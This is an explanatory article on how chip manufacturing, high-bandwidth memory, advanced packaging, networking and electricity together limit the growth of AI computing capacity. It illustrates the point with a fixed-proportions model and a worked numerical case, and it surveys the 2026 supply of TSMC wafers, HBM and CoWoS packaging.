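# How chip supply, networking and energy together limit the growth of AI compute

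## What turns a chip into usable AI compute?

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run AI models. It comes from AI accelerators, also called AI chips, which are built for the arithmetic of AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. To do useful work, an accelerator needs memory beside it, a network joining it to other chips, and a building that can supply its electricity and remove its heat. Different companies provide these things on different schedules, and a shortage of any one can leave the rest idle. Forecasts of AI's growth therefore need to account for power plants and optical links as well as chip factories.

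### The chip itself

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory, or fab, prints many copies of one circuit. Cutting the wafer yields processor dies, which do the arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, reports that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge dies, whichever firm designed them.

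Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it could do each second if its circuits never paused. For Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the common standard for comparison, that is about 10^15. Analysts add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so a 4-bit figure for one chip isn't comparable to a 16-bit figure for another.

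A bare die can hold only a small part of a model. The rest sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link moves per second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, with 180 gigabytes of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. The chip's peak speed at 4-bit precision is 9,000 trillion FLOP per second. Dividing peak speed by bandwidth shows that the chip must do about 1,100 operations on every byte it reads, or its arithmetic circuits will sit idle waiting for data.

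Advanced packaging joins dies and HBM into one working chip. TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry enough fine wiring between processor and memory, so a manufacturer without packaging capacity has no accelerators to sell, even if it has good dies and memory.

### Joining chips together

The packaged chip goes into a server, which adds the ordinary processors, storage, power supplies and network cards it needs to load programs and receive data. A server also pools the memory of several accelerators, and memory capacity can matter more than the accelerators' speed. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, so an operator has to compress the model or split it across servers. Eight of AMD's MI300X chips hold 1,536. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the software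 company dstack compared the two servers in late 2024 and found that the AMD machine produced roughly 1,970 tokens (word fragments) per second and the H100 machine 643. The AMD machine was faster even though its software was less mature at the time. This benchmark used a single model that doesn't fit in the H100 server's memory, so it doesn't rank the chips in general, but it does show that too little memory can leave processing power unused.

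Three kinds of network connect chips beyond a single server. The rack-scale network uses very fast links to let the chips in one rack, or a few racks, work almost as one machine. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, it joins 72 chips, each with 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. The cluster network connects racks inside one data center or campus. SemiAnalysis gives its bandwidth for the B300 as 800 gigabits per second, or 100 gigabytes per second. Within this family of chips, bandwidth falls by about a factor of nine at each step, from 8,000 gigabytes per second between a chip and its own memory to 900 within the rack and 100 between racks. The long-distance network is the fiber between data centers at different sites.

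Without the rack-scale network, a model too big for one server has to pass its intermediate results over links nine times slower. Without the cluster network, each rack can still answer users' questions, but the racks cannot train a model together. Chips that share a training job must regularly combine their updates over the network so that they all hold the same result, an operation called all-reduce. Training has come to depend more on the network as developers use more chips for each job. Larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, better chips for 27% and longer training for 33%, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

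A chip's utilization is the share of its peak speed that goes into useful model computation, and it falls when the chip has to wait on memory or on other chips. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization in an illustrative calculation, and a similar calculation for a current model shows how much utilization affects training time. The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took an estimated 940 septillion FLOP (9.4 × 10^26), according to Our World in Data. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s at 30% utilization does 3 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second and would need about a year for that run, compared with six months at 60%. Doubling utilization would add as much useful compute as another 100,000 chips, without the electricity needed to run them.

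### Electricity and cooling

A watt measures how fast a machine uses electricity, and a watt-hour measures how much it uses. An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts, a typical figure today, uses 1,000 watt-hours in an hour. A data center's power supply has to cover its peak draw in watts, while its electricity bill depends mostly on watt-hours. A site can therefore lack enough power to meet its peak draw even where electricity is affordable.

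Less than half of a facility's power goes to its GPUs. Epoch AI calculated the split from Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems. For each watt that the GPUs draw, the rest of the server draws another 0.53 watts. Switches and management machines outside the servers increase that total by 14%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add a further 40%. The facility therefore needs 2.44 watts for each watt that reaches the GPUs. The GPUs get about 41% of the power, the rest of the server 22%, the equipment outside the servers 9%, and the building 29%. At that rate, a site with a 100-megawatt supply can run about 41,000 GPUs of 1,000 watts each.

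The factor of 1.4 is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A site that delivered all its power to computing equipment would have a PUE of 1. PUE is usually averaged over a year, but Epoch AI uses the value at full load because the power supply has to cover the site's full load. Real sites will differ from these reference designs, partly because some types of chiller are twice as efficient as others.

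Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Operators pack chips densely because it is cheap and efficient, but dense racks need liquid cooling. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, coolant usually runs through metal plates in the racks, then transfers its heat to water, which releases it outdoors. Chips in a dense rack would have to slow down or shut off without this equipment. They also can't start without a power supply, and Epoch AI notes that expensive chips then "just sit in warehouses". This can happen because a single site can be so large. According to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for a population the size of Seattle's.

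### Training and inference

Training, which adjusts a model using vast amounts of data, keeps many thousands of chips working on the same steps for weeks. One slow link can delay them all, and the site draws high power almost continuously. Inference runs the finished model to answer separate requests, so an operator can spread the work over many smaller groups of chips. The load rises and falls with user demand.

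Inference puts more strain on memory, though. To generate each token, the chips read the model's weights (its learned numbers) from HBM. At 4-bit precision, each weight takes up half a byte and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Serving one user therefore takes about four operations per byte read, but a B200 can do 1,100 in the time it takes to read a byte, so it would run at under half a percent of its peak speed. Operators batch requests so that each read of the weights serves hundreds of them.

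Batching increases latency. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's newest rack system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, or 32 for each user, and a tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second and nine in ten requests received the first token within a fifth of a second, but total output fell to 804 tokens per second. The capacity of the same system therefore varies about sixtyfold, depending on how long its users are willing to wait.

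FLOP per second is therefore a rough guide to inference performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and links between chips evidently added a good deal of capacity that FLOP per second doesn't measure.

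### How much AI compute exists

By late 2025, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates their combined computing power at about 15 million H100-equivalents. This number is lower than the chip count because many of the chips are old or less powerful than an H100. Google's TPU v5e, for example, counts for about a fifth of an H100 in Epoch AI's sales data.

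Powering all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the number of each chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to include the rest of the data center's power use. The figure is for every chip installed and running at full power at once, so it probably overstates the actual draw. Large AI data centers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 30 gigawatts of capacity would use roughly 160 to 210 terawatt-hours a year.

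The growth rate of AI compute depends on whether it is measured by new chips sold or by the installed stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led to a rush for H100s. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant. Any slowdown could also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, raised its shipments by about 65% in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips are also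 more powerful.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it ended the year at 15 million H100-equivalents, it began at about 5 million, so the roughly 10 million added that year made up two thirds of the total. The stock would keep growing for a while even if sales stayed flat. Another 10 million in 2026 would raise it by two thirds with no growth in chip production. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold yearly growth since 2022 describes total capacity and includes the 2023 surge, so it doesn't conflict with the newer estimate of 2.5-fold.

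Electricity demand rises more slowly than computing power. The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates are equivalent to 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so computation per unit of electricity rises by about 40% a year, the same rate Epoch AI gives for leading chips. Even so, 2.3-fold a year is very fast growth for power stations to supply. Much of the demand also falls on the United States, which has received 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

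### How long each layer takes to build

A company with the money can buy tens of thousands of accelerators in about half a year if the fab to make them already exists. Building a data center to house them takes longer, and building a new fab takes longer still. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to the trade site SemiWiki. Epoch AI's best guess in 2025 was that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year between planning the compute and using it.

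Because of these differences, the layers don't expand together. When demand jumps, the quick layers respond within months, while output from the slow ones depends on decisions made several years earlier with much less information. Speed also varies within a layer. xAI opened its first Colossus data center in 122 days, helped by gas turbines. Other large projects tracked by Epoch AI take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

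Some rows below are much better supported than others. The packaging and optical figures are rough guesses, based on the reasoning that neither kind of production line needs a leading-edge fab. The transmission figure covers the wait for a transmission line and comes from a passing remark in a newsletter, Gradient Flow's *AI’s Design Constraints You Can’t Abstract Away*, so it indicates only that the wait is on the scale of years.

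| What has to be built | Typical lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New leading-edge fab | 3–5 years | Wei's figures, build plus ramp-up; Epoch AI estimates 4–5 |
| Packaging line | perhaps 1–2 years | Rough guess |
| Optical component line | perhaps 1–2 years | Rough guess |
| Data center | 1–2 years; up to about 3.6 for the largest | Epoch AI; GlobeSt |
| Gas turbine | Months for quickly installed units; 2–6 years for a large power plant | xAI's Colossus; US record for plants of 100–1,000 megawatts, from Epoch AI |
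| Transmission line | Around 7 years | Passing remark in Gradient Flow |

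## When does one scarce input cap the whole system?

Chip factories, data centers and power plants take different lengths of time to build, so some inputs are usually more plentiful than others. A surplus of one input raises output only if it can substitute for a scarce one, and the simplest model assumes it can't. In this model, which economists call a Leontief production function, each unit of output needs inputs in fixed proportions, so the input that is scarcest relative to need limits the total. A bicycle takes two wheels and one frame, so a workshop with 100 wheels and 80 frames can build only 50 bicycles, and buying more frames won't help. Agricultural scientists use the same principle, Liebig's law of the minimum, to explain why a crop that lacks one nutrient grows no better with more of another.

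### The fixed-proportions model

With chips and power as the inputs, the model is:

usable compute = *u* × min(*N*, *P*/*p*)

*N* is the number of installed chips in H100-equivalents, and *P* is the power available to run them. Each H100-equivalent needs *p* watts, including its share of servers, switches and cooling, so the available power can run *P*/*p* chips. The smaller of *N* and *P*/*p* is the binding constraint. Increasing it raises output even if the other stays fixed, while any excess of the other goes unused. Multiplying the number of running chips by their utilization, *u*, gives their useful output in H100s running at full speed.

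Utilization (*u*) falls when chips wait for memory or the network. It is outside the minimum because it affects every running chip. It also accounts for differences between chips that *N* leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts chips into H100-equivalents by their on-paper speed at 8-bit precision, which for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Doubling a chip's memory bandwidth without changing its on-paper speed therefore doesn't increase *N*, so the benefit has to be counted in *u*.

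That benefit can be large. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. These figures imply that the average H100-equivalent could do about 77% more agent work at the end of the year than at the start. A forecast that held *u* constant would have missed this gain.

### A worked case

The case below is illustrative, but its numbers are realistic in size. The world's stock of AI compute was about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and probably passed 20 million during 2026. The case's figure of 30 gigawatts is Epoch AI's estimate of the power the 2025 stock would need at full load. The power available may differ, so the figure is only a rough guide to it.

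Dividing 30 gigawatts by 15 million H100-equivalents gives 2 kilowatts each for the whole stock, old chips included. The newest sites use less. According to Epoch AI's site data, the computing equipment draws about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 in Memphis and about 1.27 at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, which brings the facility total to roughly 1.0 to 1.9 kilowatts. The case starts at 1.4 kilowatts and falls to 1.0 as newer chips come in.

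| | Start | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, *N* (H100-equivalents) | 20 million | 50 million |
| Power, *P* | 30 GW | 45 GW |
| Facility power per H100-equivalent, *p* | 1.4 kW | 1.0 kW |
| Chips that the power can run, *P*/*p* | 21.4 million | 45 million |
| Chips running | 20 million | 45 million |
| Usable compute at *u* = 0.35 | 7.0 million | 15.75 million |

At the start, the supply of chips limits the system. The available power could run another 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so about 2 gigawatts go unused. The number of chips then grows 2.5-fold while power grows only 1.5-fold, so power becomes the limit and 5 million H100-equivalents sit idle.

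Even so, the number of running chips more than doubles while the power they need rises by only about 60%, from 28 gigawatts to 45. Each gigawatt now runs 40% more chips, so the power ceiling, *P*/*p*, rises 2.1-fold (1.5 × 1.4). Looking at gigawatts alone would greatly overstate the power shortage.

Suppose better networking then raises *u* from 0.35 to 0.40. Usable compute rises from 15.75 million to 18 million, a gain of 14% with no new chips or power. To get the same gain at the old utilization, operators would need to run 51.4 million H100-equivalents, which would take 6.4 more gigawatts and 1.4 million more chips. Chips that spend less time waiting do use more electricity over a year, but the model already allows each chip its full rated power, so the site wouldn't need a larger power supply.

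An input's shadow price is the extra output from one more unit of it. At the start of the case, another H100-equivalent adds 0.35 to usable compute and another kilowatt adds nothing. After the growth, another chip adds nothing and another kilowatt adds 0.35 (*u* divided by *p*), but only for the next 5 gigawatts. By then every chip is running, and extra power adds nothing until more chips arrive.

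Market prices tend to follow shadow prices. Epoch AI found that demand for HBM outpaced supply and that HBM prices spiked in early 2026, after AI chips had taken more than 90% of HBM production in 2025. But the link is loose, because a supplier with few rivals can charge a high price for an input that isn't the scarcest, and long contracts can keep a scarce input's price low for years.

### Growth rates and slack

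The minimum rule applies to quantities, but an online calculator from Stanford's course MS&E 435 applies it to growth rates. Its default settings have chip production growing by 45% a year, memory bandwidth by 28%, energy by 15% and networks by 35%. The calculator takes the smallest figure, 15%, as the growth of total supply, then subtracts demand growth of 310% to get a "gap" of −295 percentage points.

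The page calls the calculator "a pedagogical toy, not a forecasting model" and lists its simplifications fairly. The calculator treats the inputs as independent, although more chips need more energy. It allows only one bottleneck at a time, ignores differences between regions and between training and inference, and uses annual averages for progress that comes in jumps. It works well enough for teaching students why surplus chips may be of little use. But these caveats don't cover the main problems with the 15% result.

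The biggest problem is that the calculator has no starting quantities, and therefore no slack. The slowest-growing input doesn't limit anything until the others have caught up with it. Suppose that the available power could run twice as many chips as exist, that chips grow 2.5-fold a year and that the power ceiling grows 2.1-fold. The ratio of the ceiling to the number of chips then shrinks by 16% a year, from 2.0 to 1.68, 1.41, 1.19 and finally 1.00. Power becomes binding only after about four years, and until then usable compute grows at the full 2.5-fold rate. In general, the wait in years is:

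*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*g*<sub>chips</sub> / *g*<sub>power</sub>)

Here *s* is the starting ratio of the power ceiling to the number of chips, and each *g* is the factor by which a quantity grows in a year. The worked case starts with a ratio of only 1.07, so at the same growth rates power becomes the limit after about five months. Growth rates alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether a shortage is four years or only months away.

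The calculator also leaves out energy efficiency, which improves by about 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If power grows by 15% and each watt supports 40% more computing, the amount of computing that the power supply can support rises by 61%, faster than the calculator's 45% for chips. So with efficiency included, the calculator's own figures imply that chips would run short before energy did.

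The calculator's figure for chips, 45%, is much too low, however. It is defined as growth in the total computing power manufactured each year. *Trends in AI*, from Epoch AI, tracks a similar quantity, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has been growing by 150% a year. Over three years, growth of 45% a year multiplies production by 3, while growth of 150% multiplies it by nearly 16. The calculator's figure is close to Epoch AI's 49% for the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, so it may be a rate for individual chips that was mistakenly used for the total.

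The rates for memory and networks describe individual chips and links, while those for chips and energy describe totals, so comparing them makes little sense. Epoch AI calculates total memory bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each. If manufacturers ship twice as many chips of the same design, the total doubles even though the bandwidth per chip hasn't changed. The total has grown 4.1-fold a year, an increase of 310%. That happens to match the calculator's figure for demand, and it is eleven times the 28% the calculator uses for memory.

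Chips grow by 150% and the power ceiling by 61%, so energy is again the slower of the two. If power really grows by only 15% a year, energy will eventually be the tighter limit, as the calculator shows, but the calculator's growth rate is about a quarter of the corrected one. The 15% also looks low beside the growth of some large users. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI. But one fast-growing company isn't a measure of the total, and some of its gain may have come from capacity that other customers would have used.

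The "gap" between supply and demand has the same flaw, because demand can grow faster than supply for years before exceeding it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) handles this better by estimating quantities as well as growth rates. It estimates that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The rate depends on the length of the prompts. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second and was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

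At a medium prompt length of 25,000 tokens, those chips could produce 6 billion tokens per second. Demand would overtake supply in four or five months if it started at 4 billion tokens per second, or in a little over three years if it started at 200 million. Epoch AI considers these estimates highly uncertain, and most of the uncertainty about timing comes from the starting level of demand.

### Trading one input for another

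Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. In the Leontief model σ is zero. A more general formula, which keeps σ constant but allows it to take other values, is:

*Y* = (*aX*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*Z*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

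*Y* is output, *X* and *Z* are the inputs, and *a* is the weight on *X*. Suppose the weights are equal and the inputs start in balance. Doubling *X* alone then adds nothing to output if σ is 0, 33% if σ is 0.5, and 41% if σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, no increase in *X* can more than double output while *Z* stays the same. For any σ below 1, if both inputs keep growing at constant rates, output growth eventually falls to the slower input's rate. The calculator's rule therefore describes the very long run and can be badly wrong over a few years.

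Epoch AI's analysis of Kimi K2.6 shows how the same equipment can have different values of σ. It models a rack of 72 GB200 chips that reads 8,000-token prompts and writes 1,000-token answers. Reading mostly requires arithmetic, while writing mostly requires memory bandwidth. With about 870 requests at once, the rack needs 0.9 seconds to read the prompts and 1.3 seconds to write the answers, or 2.2 seconds in total. Either faster arithmetic or faster memory would reduce that total. Because the two times add up, the rack behaves like the general formula with σ equal to 0.5.

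Chunked prefill lets the rack process the next batch of prompts while it generates the current answers. The total time is then the time for arithmetic or for moving data, whichever is longer. At this batch size both take about 1.3 seconds, so output rises by two thirds. Doubling the speed of arithmetic would have added 25% to output when the stages ran in turn, but now it adds nothing unless the operator also changes the batch size. The better schedule uses up the slack in both inputs, which brings the rack closer to fixed proportions.

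Other techniques use extra arithmetic to save memory bandwidth. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the rate at which the rack generates answers at a given batch size, and raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. Speculative decoding helps only while bandwidth is the limit, because the checking takes extra arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 also stores a compressed record of the conversation. This roughly quadruples the arithmetic in attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, but greatly reduces the data the chips have to read.

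More memory can also replace network bandwidth, as it did for AMD's server in the dstack comparison. Better algorithms can reduce how much of every input a task needs. For example, if a smaller model can do the work of a larger one, it needs less arithmetic, memory traffic and electricity. In the formula for usable compute, this gain would be another multiplier outside the minimum, alongside *u*.

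When power is scarce, operators can save it by buying more efficient chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one megawatt of GB300 systems can support 61,400 AI agents at once, compared with 2,600 for the older H200. A site with a fixed power supply could therefore serve over 20 times as many agents by replacing its H200s. These are Nvidia's own results for a single model, and the advantage may be smaller on other work. Replacing the H200s also makes sense only if new chips are available. During a chip shortage, the operator would do better to put new chips in a new building and keep the H200s running.

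When some chips use more power than others, a power shortage takes less computing capacity offline, even if operators buy nothing new. In the worked case, 50 million H100-equivalents need 50 gigawatts and only 45 are available. If every chip were identical, 5 million would have to stop. But if 10 million are older chips that need 2 kilowatts each and the other 40 million need 0.75, switching off 2.5 million of the older ones saves the missing 5 gigawatts, and 47.5 million keep running. Operators can also save power by slowing all their chips slightly, because within limits a chip's power draw falls faster than its speed.

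### Where fixed proportions are a fair approximation

The model works best for a finished site over a few months. The owner has already chosen the chips, racks and cooling, and the power connection has a fixed size, so there is little room to substitute one input for another. Over several years, almost everything can change. Designers can give a chip more memory or faster links, and buyers can choose different chips. The minimum rule is still useful over that period if the forecaster updates *p* and *u* each year, as the worked case does.

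Treating one input as the cap is also more accurate when that input is much scarcer than the other. Epoch AI uses this argument to justify estimating total time as the longer of arithmetic time and data-movement time. If moving data takes ten times as long as the arithmetic, adding the two times gives a result only 10% higher than taking the longer one. If the two times are equal, the results differ by a factor of two, unless the work overlaps. The approximation is therefore least reliable near the point where the binding constraint changes.

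Real racks also lose time to delays that neither input accounts for. Epoch AI compared its throughput estimates with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, and had to lower its figure from about 640,000 tokens per second per rack to 400,000. The original estimate was 60% too high, mostly because it left out communication between chips and assumed that chips and memory reach their advertised speeds. After the correction, Epoch AI's predictions matched the runs fairly well. Fixed proportions seem to describe a rack's behavior well, as long as the constants come from measurements.

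Applying the formula to the whole world introduces a different error, because a spare megawatt in one place can't run an idle chip in another. For example, one site might have 100,000 chips and power for 60,000, while a second has 50,000 chips and power for 90,000. Together they have enough power for all 150,000 chips, but only 110,000 can run. Companies can correct some of this by sending new chips to the sites with spare power, but moving installed chips is slow and expensive. The world as a whole can therefore have twice the power its chips need while some data centers have chips they can't switch on.

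## What limits the supply of AI chips?

The fixed-proportions model also applies to AI chip production, where the inputs are leading-edge wafers, HBM and advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 10% of its leading-edge wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, but more HBM and packaging mostly had to come from new production lines.

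Wafers became much scarcer in 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argue in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article from March, that chip and memory factories now limit AI compute more than packaging does.

| Input | Main makers | Supply | AI's share in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers (N3 and N5) | TSMC, about 90% | About 3.8 million wafers in 2025 | 10–12% | AI takes just under 60% of N3 |
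| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion in 2025 | About 90% | Sold out |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025; 90,000–110,000 expected a year later | 87% or slightly more | Easing in March, very tight by July |

The 2025 shares cover only the four designers' accelerators, while the 60% figure also includes the ordinary processors and network chips that go into AI data centers.

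### Leading-edge wafers

A fab builds a circuit in dozens of layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern and deposit new material. The process takes months. Epoch AI estimates the price of a wafer made with N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometer processes, at $17,000–22,000. Between 15% and 50% of the accelerator dies on a wafer fail testing, which leaves dozens that work.

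Until recently, N3 mainly produced chips for phones and PCs, while most AI accelerators used the older N5 family. AI chips are now moving to N3 almost all at once. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do some of the processors and network switches that work with them. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027.

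The increase is large in absolute terms. SemiAnalysis counted about 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, 60% of a year's output would be roughly 900,000 wafers. The four designers used only about 380,000 N3 and N5 wafers combined in 2025.

Moving a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026 to AI chips would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if suppliers could provide the memory and packaging. But this would be a one-time gain. When AI chips already use 86% of N3 capacity, taking all the rest would increase their wafer supply by only 16%.

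TSMC is also getting more out of the fabs it has. It is converting N5 machines to N3, moving some steps to other fabs and running its lines above their rated capacity. N3 wafers brought in $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they made up a third of TSMC's wafer revenue, or about $13 billion if wafers' share of total sales stayed the same. Higher prices must explain some of that 60% rise, but N3 output probably also grew quite a lot within a year.

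Larger gains will require new fabs. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report and transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, a new N3 fab in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. A second new fab in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its capacity for N2, the next family of processes, in 2027. At first this will help AI indirectly, as phone makers move to N2 and free up N3 wafers for AI chips.

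Reports of the October call differ slightly on how soon the shortage might ease. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that chief executive C.C. Wei couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders as TSMC expands.

### High-bandwidth memory

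HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A factory thins the DRAM dies, runs vertical wiring through them and bonds 8 or 12 of them into a stack. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026.

This is partly because the vertical wiring takes up space that could have held memory cells. Stacking also makes failure more likely, since one bad die or bond can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers succeeded 98% of the time, only 78% of stacks would work. Customers make this harder by asking for more speed. Nvidia wants HBM4 to carry about 11 gigabits per second on each pin, which memory makers struggle to achieve with acceptable yields.

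Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of the DRAM bits that buyers want in 2026. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, those bits need about 22% of all DRAM wafers, and if it takes four times as much, they need 28%. Each extra gigabit of HBM therefore uses wafer area that could have made three or four gigabits of DRAM for phones, PCs and servers.

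Demand for HBM has grown partly because each accelerator needs more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B300 has 288. Rubin Ultra, a later Nvidia chip, will have about four times as much as Rubin. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, while the whole market about doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion. US export controls freed some supply when they cut off Chinese buyers in December 2024, but the four US designers still took about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025. Their share was about 97% by the end of the year, though that figure is less reliable because it depends on how Epoch AI treats Nvidia's inventory. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

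In 2026 the shortage spread to ordinary memory, which reduced memory makers' incentive to switch wafers to HBM. HBM used to earn higher margins than other DRAM, but by March the price of ordinary DRAM had risen so fast that its margins were close to, or even above, those on HBM, which makers had sold under earlier contracts. Buyers who want more HBM will probably have to agree to higher prices for 2027. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei admitted that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 68%.

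Expensive memory also raises the price of phones and PCs, which reduces sales and frees N3 wafers and a small amount of memory. A 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 3% of the world's DRAM. If memory makers used all of that capacity for HBM, giving up three bits of DRAM for each bit of HBM, they would meet only about a tenth of HBM demand.

Memory makers can't expand quickly either, because they lack factory space. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three suppliers have effectively sold out and that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines.

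### Advanced packaging

The fine wiring in a CoWoS package runs through an interposer, a thin slice of silicon under the dies and HBM. Interposers are cut from wafers, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month. TSMC's capacity grew from roughly 15,000 at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, an increase that would be hard to match in leading-edge fabs.

Packaging limited supply the most in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. Their share fell to about 85% as TSMC added capacity. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS supply as tight but easing, and saw no reason for TSMC to build more packaging lines than its N3 wafers could fill. They also noted that other companies can do some of the packaging. Amkor has packaged H200s for Nvidia, and Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB, Intel's rival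 to CoWoS.

By July, however, Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." He welcomed Intel's competition, because TSMC sells more wafers if someone else can package the dies. This and the earlier account can both be right. The year-end figures suggest that average CoWoS capacity is about 60% higher in 2026 than in 2025, while the number of N3 wafers going to AI is growing much faster. Packaging lines sized for TSMC's original N3 plan would have been too small once it found ways to produce more wafers.

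Larger packages also take up more packaging capacity. TSMC measures package size in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 860 square millimeters. TSMC now mass-produces five-reticle packages and is developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions. By area alone, a wafer can fit at most 16 five-reticle interposers or 5 fourteen-reticle ones. The real numbers are lower because large rectangles leave much of a round wafer unused. Packaging capacity measured in wafers could therefore grow by half without yielding any more finished packages, although each larger package would hold more dies and memory.

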